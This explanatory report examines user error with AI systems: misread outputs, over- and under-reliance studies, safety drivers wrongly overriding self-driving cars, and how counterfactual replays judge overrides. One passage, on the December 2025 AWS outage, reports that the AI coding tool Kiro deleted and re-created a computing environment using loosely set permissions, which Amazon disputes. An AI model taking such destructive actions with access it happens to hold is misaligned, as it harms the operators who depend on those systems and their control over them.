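# User error with AI systems: misread outputs, wrong inputs and mistaken overrides

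## What user error means

User error occurs when someone who operates or relies on an AI system makes a mistake that contributes to harm. The person may misread an output, enter the wrong data, use the system without training, or stop it when it is working correctly. Drivers, nurses, programmers and people who ask a chatbot a question all make such mistakes.

Suppose a car that is driving itself meets an obstacle and starts to steer into the next lane. The person in the driver's seat takes fright and seizes the wheel halfway through. *Do you trust me?* (2023), a test-track study of drivers' reactions to such manoeuvres, cites a simulator experiment in which drivers who intervened during a critical lane change tended to leave the lane unsafely or hit the obstacle. (The experimenters had told them to intervene, so this shows what an intervention can do and not how often people choose one.)

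A community health worker in India might ask a chatbot about a medicine, get a false answer and give a patient the wrong dose. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) discusses this as a risk, not a recorded event.

Neither person wanted to hurt anyone, but both acted on a false belief about whether the machine was right. The driver rejected a correct action, and the health worker accepted an incorrect answer.

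### What the definition takes in

An error can be "unintended" even when the action is deliberate, because the person did not intend the action to be wrong. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also uses the word. It defines a human error as an unintended action or decision that departs from an accepted standard and leads to an undesirable outcome. Read literally, this excludes both people above, since the driver intended to seize the wheel and the health worker intended to give that dose. But HSE also counts it as an error when someone does the wrong thing believing it to be right.

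Doing nothing can also be an error. The international usability standard for medical devices defines "use error" to include a user's lack of action as well as their actions, according to MedDeviceGuide, a guide to the standard.

"Contributes" means the mistake need not be the only cause, or even the main one. An explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven in 1994 injured 26 people. In HSE's account, staff tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down, but the control system also gave a false reading of a valve, and the operators had no proper overview of the process.

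The definition also requires harm, so it is narrower than the everyday meaning of "user error". It excludes a driver who wrongly takes over from a self-driving system on an empty road and causes no harm. Laboratory experiments mostly count harmless mistakes like this, so their error rates don't show how often accidents happen.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by what went wrong in the person's planning, memory or execution. His *Human error* (2000) lists slips, lapses, mistakes and procedural violations among the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a system. HSE uses the same types and gives examples from industry.

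A slip is a mistake in carrying out a sound plan. A chemist transposed two figures when calculating a quantity, so a reaction ran with 70% of the base it needed, and the resulting explosion destroyed the plant. An equivalent slip with an AI dosing tool would be a nurse entering 51 instead of 15.

A lapse is a failure of memory. One of HSE's examples is a tanker driver who stopped to answer a telephone and then drove away with the hose still attached. An engineer has a lapse when they give an AI agent temporary access to live systems and forget to withdraw it.

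In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. HSE divides mistakes into two kinds. In a rule-based mistake, people apply a familiar rule that does not fit. HSE describes an operator who knew that a certain tank took about 30 minutes to fill, but a wider pipe now filled it much faster. He ignored the high-level alarms because he thought the tank could not be full yet, and it overflowed. An operator could dismiss an AI model's warning for the same reason. In a knowledge-based mistake, people reason through an unfamiliar situation and reach the wrong conclusion, as the health worker with the false answer could.

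User error does not include violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. The OECD's *Intoxicated Driver Relies on Tesla Autopilot, Car Stops on Florida Highway* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a drunk driver who relied on her car's automation and fell asleep. The system detected that she was unresponsive and stopped the car on the highway. She may not have meant to fall asleep, but driving drunk is a violation regardless of what the car can do.

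The distinction between user errors and violations is not always clear. HSE notes that violations are rarely malicious, that most come from a wish to get the job done, and that people often mistake errors caused by poor training for violations. HSE's list of "routine violations" includes new workers who copy their colleagues without realising that the method is wrong. Because those workers did not know, they have not committed a violation by HSE's definition, and their mistake is a user error.

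Medical device rules differ on what counts as "abnormal use". *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines it as intentional acts or omissions that amount to violative or reckless use or sabotage, and that no reasonable interface design could control. According to the trade publication Medtec China, the international standard defines it much more broadly. If a nurse knowingly skips a confirmation screen to save time, that might or might not be abnormal use, depending on the definition. The difference matters because both sets of rules let manufacturers disregard abnormal use in usability testing.

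User error is distinct from malicious misuse. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) sorts failures by human intent. A failure is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, negligent if somebody could have, intentional if someone caused it deliberately but without malice, and malicious if the aim was to do damage. The paper classes the use of fake pizza pictures to earn points in a Domino's Pizza app as malicious. Its examples of negligence include a sign whose Welsh text read "I am not in the office at the moment", presumably because whoever ordered it mistook an automatic reply for a translation. This was a careless user error. Carelessness affects how much blame a person deserves, but it does not turn a mistake into misuse.

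### Faults in the system and in its design

Some failures are purely system malfunctions, in which the user has done nothing wrong. *AI Failures* (Banerjee and Chanda, 2020) describes an Amazon Echo speaker in Portland that recorded a couple's conversation about hardwood floors and sent it to one of their contacts without their knowledge.

Malfunction and user error can also occur together, and people then disagree about which to call it. After Amazon's cloud service had an outage in December 2025, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes, and that it had deleted and re-created a computing environment. Amazon denied that AI was the cause. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, a spokesperson blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". Fortune (2026) adds that internal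 Amazon documents about a wider "trend of incidents" at first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that, according to CNBC, the reference disappeared before the meeting about them.

Setting permissions too loosely is a human mistake, and if the spokesperson is right, it contributed to the outage, but it doesn't follow that the cause was "not AI". If the Financial Times is also right, the tool then did something destructive with those permissions, and the outage had two causes.

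A design-induced error is a user's mistake that the product's design made likely. It is harder to separate because it is still a user error, but Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions helps. An active failure is the unsafe act, and its effect is usually short-lived. Latent conditions, such as an untrustworthy alarm, an unworkable procedure or too few staff, come from earlier decisions by designers, builders and managers, and can have no effect for years. The two usually combine, so one event can involve both a nurse's slip and a keypad design that made the slip likely. The FDA accordingly asks manufacturers to improve their designs to minimise use errors. How much a bad design reduces the user's blame is a separate dispute.

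### Two meanings of "misuse"

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley proposed four terms for how people deal with automation, and later writers on AI borrowed heavily from them. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off, as when a driver turns on motorway assistance and turns it off at the exit. *Misuse* is relying on automation so much that the person fails to monitor it or makes worse judgements. A recruiter misuses a screening model by letting its ranking stand without opening the applications.

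*Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley trace it mostly to false alarms, which designers permit because they overlook how rare the danger is. In a hypothetical example, an AI monitor looks for a condition that 1 patient in 1,000 has. It catches every case and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 patients it will sound about 51 times, and only one of those alarms will be real, so nurses who learn to ignore it will be right about 50 times out of 51.

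*Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard for human performance and leave people to do the rest. For example, an insurer might automate its claims decisions and leave one clerk to approve several hundred a day. Abuse is not user error, but Parasuraman and Riley argue that it promotes both misuse and disuse, so their scheme already includes errors that come from design.

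Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" for innocent errors, which causes confusion. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, keep the term and specify that the person violates the system's assumptions "inadvertently". Scott and Yampolskiy object to the word because it implies a deliberate act. The OECD's *Survey Highlights Road Safety Risks from Misuse of AI Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) reports the worries of more than 1,000 transport specialists about "misuse and misunderstanding", a phrase that would cover both a drunk driver and a confused one. This report uses "misuse" in its ordinary, deliberate sense. It calls Parasuraman and Riley's misuse "over-reliance" and their disuse "under-reliance".

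### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give older examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

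The system is either right or wrong, and the user either follows or rejects its advice, so there are four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured all four. The study asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time. The percentages below are shares of all decisions.

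| | User follows the system | User rejects the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Correct reliance: 54.2% | Under-reliance: 20.8% |
| **System wrong** | Over-reliance: 15.3% | Correct override: 9.7% |

Participants rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of decisions, and these rejections were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Participants were right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

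They could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, since they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the right advice. But right advice was three times as common, so they rejected more right advice than wrong. If those two rates held for a less accurate system, overriding would help more often than it hurt once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Whether an override is likely to help therefore depends on the system's accuracy as well as the person's judgement.

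Under-reliance was also the more common error in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Over-reliance rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

A common error can still do less harm than a rare one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* treats over-reliance as the more serious failure, because a health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers. That seems right for a clinic, where there is time to ask somebody. It applies poorly to a swerving car, where a driver who rejects the system's manoeuvre has perhaps a second to find a better one.

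The table has limits because a person may agree with an AI without relying on it, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. Mishra and colleagues recorded only final decisions, so some of their 54.2% must be people who would have given the same answer unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records each person's own decision before the advice appears and counts over-reliance as a switch from a right answer to a wrong one. This works in a laboratory, but not when a car brakes automatically, because the driver's own judgement isn't recorded first. Lee and See add that reliance is often a matter of degree, as when someone leaves the automation on but keeps a hand near the wheel.

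Over-reliance requires the system to be wrong, so every case involves a fault in the system as well as one in the user. A mistaken override, which is a form of under-reliance, is the purest form of user error because the system was right, provided someone can show that it was.

### Who does what, and how much the car does

The developer builds an AI system, the deployer is the organisation that puts it into use, and the end user operates it or acts on its output. With the health chatbot, these might be a software company, a public health programme and the health worker. The patient has none of these roles but bears the harm. A single company can fill several roles. Waymo develops self-driving cars, runs them on public roads and has employed safety drivers, who are trained to sit in a test vehicle and may take control.

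In cars, the user's duties depend on the level of automation, which the engineering body SAE (originally the Society of Automotive Engineers) grades from 0 to 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while the human watches the road throughout and stays ready to take over. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) describes systems at these levels as capable of the entire driving task on a sustained basis, though possibly only within set conditions. At Level 3, the human need not watch the road but must respond when the system asks for a takeover. At Level 4, the car does not need a human to take over while it is operating within its set conditions.

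Depending on the car's level of automation, the same steering movement can be the driver's duty or an interruption. A Level 2 driver is responsible for responding to obstacles, so ignoring one is a failure. At Level 3, the driver might cut off a sound evasive manoeuvre even though the system had issued no takeover request. In either car, a human action that replaces or blocks what the car was doing is an override. The resulting switch to manual driving is a disengagement, a term that also covers switches started by the system.

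### Is a safety driver a user?

Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a crash in which the company's test driver took control, changed lanes and hit a motorcyclist. Waymo calls such drivers "professional vehicle operators" and describes their training as rigorous, so they are not much like ordinary car owners, who may have read little of the manual.

People employed by a developer to take over from a system under test are arguably not users. In Reason's terms they belong to the system's defences, alongside the alarms and automatic shutdowns, so their failures are failures of the test programme. And if an end user is by definition someone distinct from the developer, the developer's own employees probably do not qualify.

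Pay and training don't determine whether someone is a user. Pilots and surgeons have both, and they are users of their equipment. HSE observes that slips and lapses happen to the most experienced and best-motivated people. The definition depends on what a person does with a system, and a safety driver operates one, forms beliefs about what it will do and can override it wrongly. The driver is also a separate party from the firm that employs them. Amazon has applied the term to its own staff, attributing an outage to "user error" by its engineers.

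A safety driver is a user, so a safety driver's mistaken override is a user error. The driver's employment still matters in assigning responsibility, because the company that reports the mistake also chose and trained the driver and wrote the instructions on when to take the wheel.

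## Drivers who override a self-driving car

A driver who takes over from a self-driving car replaces the car's plan with their own, usually without knowing what the car's plan was. Many times a second, the car's sensors measure the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and people, and its software predicts where they will go and works out a path and a speed. The driver relies on the view through the windscreen and in the mirrors, and on the feel of the car's movement. They can tell that the car has started to brake or turn, but often not why, and they can't see where the software will steer next.

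### How a takeover works

In an override, the driver takes control without a request from the system. The driver notices something alarming, decides to act, moves a hand or foot, and presses or turns a control far enough for the car to register it. Other takeovers begin when the system requests one, for example because the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle.

Pressing the brake, or a cancel button if the car has one, normally turns off automated driving completely. The steering wheel is more complicated because the car has to distinguish a deliberate turn from the weight of a resting hand. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* describes a research vehicle in which drivers could override an automatic swerve only by steering against it beyond a set threshold.

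In many driver-assistance systems, pressing the accelerator overrides only part of the automation. The car speeds up and will not brake automatically, but it continues to steer itself. The driver may not realise that they have overridden anything.

Once the automation is off, the driver takes over the car at its current speed, position and angle on the road, possibly halfway through a lane change.

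In *Do you trust me?*, researchers timed a driver who intervened while a self-driving car was swerving round an obstacle at about 45 mph. The driver's foot moved towards the brake after 0.2 seconds and a hand moved towards the wheel after 0.46 seconds, but the driver pressed the brake only after 2.31 seconds. At that speed, the car would have covered about 46 metres in that time, and it was already moving into the next lane.

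### Mountain View, 2018: the driver changes lanes

At 7:16 a.m. on 19 October 2018, a Waymo minivan was driving itself west along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, at about 21 mph. The weather was clear and the road was dry. Waymo described the collision that followed in its *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*, filed with the state on standard form OL 316.

The van was in Lane 2, the middle of three according to a newspaper account carried by Government Technology. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car in Lane 1, to the van's left, began to move into Lane 2 to avoid it. Waymo's test driver switched to manual control and started to change into Lane 3, on the right. A motorcyclist had been travelling behind the van at about 28 mph and had just entered Lane 3 to overtake it. The motorcycle and the van's right rear corner collided. The motorcyclist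 reported injuries and went to hospital, and the van's bumper had minor damage.

Waymo's two accounts differ on how urgent the situation was. Waymo wrote on the form that the driver took control "out of an abundance of caution", but its public statement said that the other car had moved "abruptly" and that the driver reacted quickly to avoid what he thought would be a collision. A driver who expects a crash within a second may not have time to check the lane he is about to enter, whereas a driver who is only being cautious does. Neither account includes the distance to the merging car or whether the Waymo driver looked in his mirror.

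Checking the mirror too early might not have helped. The motorcycle was only 7 mph faster than the van, so it gained about 3 metres a second and would have needed nearly two seconds to draw level from one van's length behind. But it had only just changed lanes, so a driver who glanced right a moment earlier could have seen an empty lane and then turned his attention to the car on his left.

The driver's error was to move into a lane that was not clear. Taking control was part of his job, even if it proved unnecessary. If he had taken control and braked in Lane 2 instead of changing lanes, he would still have overridden the software, but he would have left Lane 3 to the motorcyclist. In Waymo's simulation, the software did roughly this, slowing down and shifting slightly within its lane.

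A similar collision happened in Los Angeles in January 2025. Waymo described it in *Report 30270-9911* (2025), a crash report it had to file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A Waymo car was again in the middle of three lanes when a car ahead began to merge, this time from the right. The test driver took over and moved left, and the rear of the Waymo car touched an SUV slightly behind it in the left lane. Nobody reported an injury.

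In other overrides, the driver took over and made a different movement. In San Francisco in March 2023, a Waymo car was merging into the rightmost lane when its test driver took over and accelerated into the back of a stopped car, according to NHTSA's *Report 30531-5330* (2023). In Austin in June 2026, a car from Zoox, another self-driving company, was waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Its operator took over after the driver of an oncoming SUV made a hand gesture, and a collision followed after the operator began the turn, according to NHTSA's *Report 30610-15465* (2026).

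Four crashes are too few to show how often overrides go wrong, but some counts cover more crashes. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) analyses US crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which automated driving had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. One category is the sideswipe between vehicles travelling in the same direction, as happened in Mountain View and Los Angeles.

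| Who was driving at the time of the sideswipe | Crashes | Test or driverless vehicle struck the other |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, after an intentional takeover | 24 | 8 (33%) |
| Automation, with a safety driver present | 30 | 1 (3%) |
| Automation, with no safety driver | 242 | 8 (3%) |

These figures don't establish that safety drivers make sideswipes ten times more likely to be the test vehicle's doing, and Espeland makes no safety claim. Safety drivers take over when something already looks dangerous, so they start from worse situations. Many of the driverless vehicles were also barely in a position to strike anything. Of those that another vehicle sideswiped, 43% had stopped, 24% were picking up passengers and 10% were parked. The count also includes only crashes, so it leaves out every takeover that prevented one.

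By the companies' own estimates, takeovers do prevent crashes. Korosec (2016), in *Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents*, reported Google's finding that its cars would have had 13 accidents if test drivers had not taken control, and would have been at fault in 10 of them. About a month later, a Google test driver erred by not taking control. Government Technology reported that the car was pulling back into its lane as a bus approached from behind. The driver saw the bus but assumed it would yield and let the car continue, and the car hit the side of the bus.

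A safety driver therefore can't avoid error by always taking over or never taking over. The software was also much less capable in 2016 than it is now, so a takeover policy that suited Google's early cars could be wrong for a current one.

### San Francisco, 2016: the driver takes over and does nothing

On 8 January 2016, a Nissan Leaf that the start-up Cruise Automation was testing hit a parked, unoccupied Toyota Prius on 7th Street in San Francisco. Cruise told the state that the car had begun to move left within its lane and was starting to correct to the right when the driver took manual control. The driver "did not change the path of the vehicle", and it ran into the Prius.

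Reporters disagreed about who was at fault when a self-driving car crashed in San Francisco after its driver took control. CIO's *San Francisco has had its first autonomous car accident* emphasised that the computer's steering error started the episode. Consumerist's *Self-Driving Car Involved In Crash… After Driver Takes Control* concluded that a human apparently caused the crash.

Both accounts rest on the same few sentences from Cruise, which, as CIO pointed out, had not reported how much time the driver had to react. An attentive driver could have steered away or stopped within three seconds, so failing to do so would be an error of inaction by the user. If the driver had only half a second, almost nothing could have been done, and the car would have hit the Prius on a path that the software had chosen.

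The takeover itself may also have caused the crash. The software was in the middle of a correction. If it would have straightened the wheel before reaching the Prius, the driver switched it off too soon and held the car on a course that was meant to be temporary. In that case, the driver may have continued the software's unfinished maneuver, unlike the Mountain View driver, who made a move of his own. Cruise's description neither supports this explanation nor rules it out.

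Sometimes a takeover comes too late to make a difference. In a California report from December 2024, Waymo described a crash in which its car was stopped at a red light. An SUV coming from the opposite direction ran the light, hit another car and headed straight for the Waymo car, whose test driver switched to manual mode immediately before the impact. In San Francisco in December 2021, an SUV cut across two lanes in front of a Waymo car, which was already slowing down when its test driver took over. NHTSA's *Report 30270-1815* contains no sign that the takeover made the crash better or worse. A human was technically driving in both crashes, but that alone is not evidence of user error.

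### Texas, 2026: the driver presses the accelerator

In Espeland's data, safety drivers are involved in a shrinking share of light-vehicle crashes. Crashes that followed a safety driver's intentional takeover fell from 28% of the total in 2021 to 3% in 2025, while crashes of cars with no safety driver rose from 5% to 89%. But ordinary owners still supervise driver-assistance systems and can override them at any time.

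On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a person inside. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) presents the first findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. The car was on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at a junction where through traffic had to turn right, but the car continued straight off the road and into the house. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

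The 44-year-old driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a Level 2 driver-assistance system despite its name. Data from the car indicated that he had overridden it by fully pressing the accelerator and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

The driver had told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). This and the NTSB's finding could both be true, because the system could still have been steering if the accelerator overrode only the speed control. But the override had made the car too fast for the system to steer it through the turn. A right-angle turn with a radius of 12 metres, at 70 mph, would need a sideways acceleration of about 8 g, and a road car's tyres can manage roughly 1 g.

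The NTSB has not established why the driver pressed the accelerator. He might have meant to brake and hit the wrong pedal, which would be a slip, or he might have wanted to go faster, which at that speed on that street would be a violation. If he pressed it because of a medical emergency, it would be neither a slip nor a violation.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, wrote that the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That fits a driver who believed his foot was on the brake and pushed harder when the car didn't slow down, but it also fits a driver who lost consciousness. The newspaper also reported that police said the driver was not drunk and was cooperating.

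If this was a slip, it was a user error, but of a different kind from the one in Mountain View, where Waymo's driver judged that he needed to act. A driver who presses the wrong pedal has made no judgement about the automation, so more trust in the system would not have stopped him.

The NTSB's report of 15 July left all aspects of the crash under investigation and the probable cause undetermined, but some press accounts went further. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* opened with a summary that described the NTSB as naming the driver, not the software, as the cause. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, and the victim's family is suing him and Tesla, according to KPRC AM 950's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026).

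### The driver blocks the car's lane change

In Mountain View, the human left the lane that the car was keeping to. Designers of automated steering worry about the reverse error, in which the car begins to change lanes to avoid an obstacle and the human stops it. No clear instance of this has surfaced in California's collision reports or in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

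That is weak evidence that it never happens. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, used a language model to extract information from 970 of the California reports and classed 156 of them as lane-change or merge conflicts. The reports gave an event's broad outline far more reliably than the details of how the vehicles interacted, with average scores of 0.97 and 0.48. A blocked lane change is one of those details. If the driver grabs the wheel as the car begins to swerve, a witness may see only a car that failed to avoid something, and the developer's logs may be the only record of the swerve.

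The closest documented case is a Zoox crash in San Francisco in January 2026. According to NHTSA's *Report 30610-14090* (2026), an SUV ahead of the Zoox vehicle pulled into the parking lane, then swerved back out without signalling. The Zoox vehicle braked hard and tried to steer left. Its operator then switched off the automation and continued braking, and the two vehicles collided. A passenger reported soreness.

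The operator may have blocked the car's manoeuvre, since the car was steering away when the operator took over. But Zoox described the contact as unavoidable, and did not mention a lane change or the operator's steering in its report. The override was a mistake if the operator held the car straight when a little more steering would have cleared the SUV. If there was no room on the left, the operator did no harm and perhaps prevented a second collision.

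A hypothetical example shows what could go wrong. A car is driving itself at 67 mph (30 metres a second) in the right-hand lane of a motorway at night, and a broken-down vehicle without lights is 55 metres ahead. If the car braked at 0.8 g, near the limit on a dry road, it would need 57 metres to stop and would hit the vehicle at about 14 mph. The next lane is 3.5 metres to the left. Moving there at a sideways acceleration of 0.5 g would take 1.7 seconds, in which the car would travel 51 metres. The sensors have found that lane empty, so the car swerves.

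The driver has not seen the obstacle. They feel the car lurch to the left, think it has malfunctioned, and turn the wheel back after half a second. Straightening the car takes another half-second, by which time it has moved only 1.2 metres sideways and covered 30 of the 55 metres to the obstacle. The driver then sees the obstacle and brakes as hard as possible, but even with no further delay, the car hits it at about 50 mph.

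This would be a case of mode confusion, because the driver had a false belief about what the car was doing. The outcome is much worse than if the car had just braked or the driver had reacted more slowly. Once the car is more than halfway across, the software itself has to turn the wheel back to straighten up in the new lane, so a driver who does the same then interferes much less.

The example works only because the left lane was empty. If the sensors had missed a motorcyclist there, the same turn of the wheel could have saved a life. The driver has half a second to choose and cannot tell which situation they are in.

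### How drivers react when the car swerves

*Do you trust me?* is the most direct test of whether drivers would interfere like this, because the researchers, from Virginia Tech and Ford, used a real car and left people free to intervene.

An experimenter in the back seat drove the supposedly automated car with a second set of controls, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". The 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, first spent about two hours on public roads switching between manual driving, driver assistance and apparent Level 3 automation. The researchers had told them that at Level 3 they did not need to watch the road or keep their hands on the wheel.

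The participants then followed another car on a test track at about 45 mph. That car moved or braked to reveal a cardboard box in the road, and the participants' own car either braked to a stop or swerved round the box, without needing any input from them.

Of the 34 people with usable video, 2 intervened, one during a swerve and one while the car was braking. Another 9 reached for the controls but did not take over. Failure to notice does not explain why so few intervened, since 22 of the 34 were looking ahead just before the manoeuvre began, including both who took over. Of the 12 who were looking elsewhere, 3 reached for the wheel without taking over.

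An intervention rate of 2 in 34 is about 6%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 20%. Participants also knew that an experimenter behind them could take control, which may have made them calmer than they would be alone. The researchers acknowledge this could have affected the results.

The manoeuvres were also gentle, at about 0.3 g. The paper reports that the car was 1.5 seconds from the box when the manoeuvre began, but this doesn't fit its other figures. At 45 mph, the stated distance of 78 metres takes 3.9 seconds to cover. Stopping in the available space from 78 metres requires about the reported 0.3 g, whereas starting 1.5 seconds away would have required nearly 1 g. The participants probably had more time than the paper suggests, and so less reason to panic.

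More people intervened in simulators when the situation was more urgent or the automation could no longer continue driving. *Do you trust me?* cites an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which between 15.7% and 25.5% of drivers took over while the car was braking hard for a vehicle that had cut in, sometimes causing a collision. In another experiment, by Karakaya and Bengler, over half intervened as the car brought itself to a safe state. Neither situation matches a sudden swerve round an obstacle, so the intervention rate for the blocked lane change remains unknown.

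The researchers concluded that both drivers who intervened had acted safely. This is convincing for the driver in the swerving car, because the car was already changing lanes when the driver pressed the brake, and it followed much the same path as it did for everyone else. The other driver's case is more troubling, because that car was braking in its lane and would have stopped about 9 metres short of the box. The driver took over and steered into the next lane instead, as Waymo's driver had in Mountain View. This was safe because the next lane of the test track was clear.

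Roche, Becker and Thüring (2022), in *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control*, studied how people drive after taking over. In a simulator, 60 drivers each made eight double lane changes round obstacles, and had to take over whenever they heard a certain sound. The researchers varied how close the obstacle was and how much of the tyres' grip the manoeuvre used. Drivers reacted very fast and correctly recognised which situations were more dangerous, but they braked and steered harder than necessary, which made them more likely to leave the lane or crash.

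The drivers therefore reacted soon enough and understood the danger, but they overdid their response. A warning that made them react sooner or take the danger more seriously might not help, and the researchers instead suggest a system that assists the driver during the takeover.

A more drastic remedy is to stop the driver from interfering. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* tested a version of this with 45 people on a test track. During an automatic swerve, one group's car disconnected the steering wheel from the wheels on the road, although drivers could still regain control by steering hard enough against the swerve. This car avoided obstacles better than one in which drivers could directly resist the swerve with their hands. But when the researchers triggered an unnecessary swerve, drivers in the disconnected car were less able to counteract it.

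Hesse, Schieben and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center weighed the danger of drivers' mistaken reactions against the danger of software mistakes in two simulator studies and one test-track study. Making a car harder to override reduces the first danger but increases the second, so the right setting depends on how often each kind of mistake occurs. The law also limits how hard designers can make it to override the car. Roche and colleagues note that drivers must always be able to take over during automated driving, so some will do it at the wrong moment.

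## How to tell whether an override was a mistake

After the Mountain View crash, Waymo announced that its software would have avoided the motorcyclist if the test driver had left it on. It seems to follow that he was wrong to take over, but the argument needs three premises:

- Without the takeover, the car would have moved as it does in the company's simulation.
- Everyone else on the road would have moved as the simulation assumes.
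- The driver could have known at the time that leaving the software on was safer.

If the simulation is right about the car and everyone else, the override made things worse and so counts as under-reliance, whatever the driver knew. But a sensible decision can also make things worse, so whether the decision was bad depends on what the driver knew.

### How a replay works

A counterfactual simulation replays an event on a computer to estimate what would have happened without the human's action. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo runs these simulations.

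Engineers give the driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, along with the sensor recordings, and let it drive a simulated car. Then they compare the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of other road users. If two paths overlap, there might have been a collision, so the engineers replace what the other person did after the takeover with a model of how people try to avoid collisions. The model includes a reaction time and limits on how hard someone can brake or swerve. If there is still a collision, the engineers estimate its severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

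The estimate of the car's own movement is fairly reliable because everything up to the takeover really happened and the simulation covers only the next few seconds. Schwall and colleagues also used the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version would have made the software look better than it was, because the engineers had already learned from these events. But the sensor recordings come from the path the human drove, so they become a poorer guide as the simulated car moves away from it.

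### How would everyone else have reacted?

Schwall and colleagues give a hypothetical example of what can go wrong. A self-driving car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the software keeps slowing down. But the car behind had no reason to slow in reality, so its recorded path runs through the simulated car, even though any attentive driver would have braked.

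Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *ReactSim-Bench* on 2,636 traffic scenarios. In each one, they made a self-driving car depart from its recorded path. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, at least one hit the car in 83% of scenarios. The researchers chose scenarios that required a reaction, so the figure for ordinary takeovers would be lower.

The researchers then let AI models control the other vehicles. With the best model, the average number of vehicles that hit the self-driving car through their own fault fell from 0.98 per scenario to 0.14. But the same model produced only 0.01 such collisions per scenario when it also controlled the self-driving car and could coordinate all the vehicles' movements. Models that imitated recorded driving more closely did not always react better. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed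 Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly notes that models that learn by imitation can match recorded traffic and still respond implausibly when something changes. Waymo's task is easier because its models need to predict only a brief evasive reaction, and the company calibrated them on real collisions and near-collisions.

A replay can also miss a crash. Suppose a safety driver brakes hard, and a cyclist alongside notices and stops. In the replay, the software drives on, but the recorded cyclist still stops, so the paths never overlap. Without the braking to warn them, the real cyclist might have ridden into the car. Waymo's method, as Schwall and colleagues describe it, uses its model of human reactions only after an overlap, so it wouldn't catch this.

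The result of a replay sometimes depends almost entirely on an assumption about one person. In one of Waymo's replays, a vehicle was coming the wrong way down the self-driving car's lane. The simulated car braked to a stop, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The engineers had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. That was a reasonable guess from the way the person was driving, but an alert driver might have avoided the car.

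People's reaction times vary, and Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that this variation can determine whether a simulated collision happens. For simplicity, their model still gives a single response to each situation. They describe the replays as "informative, but not definitive".

A replay cannot always show whether a crash would have happened without the override. In August 2016, a Waymo car was slowing for a pedestrian in Mountain View when its test driver took over and braked. A driver merging behind it ran into the back of the car. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the street, December 2016* (2016), a replay showed that the software would also have stopped, but a little less sharply and closer to the crossing. The company wrote that there was "no way to know" whether this would have prevented the collision, and that its test driver was "100% correct" to brake. Whether the cars would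 still have collided depended on when the other driver looked up and how quickly they then braked.

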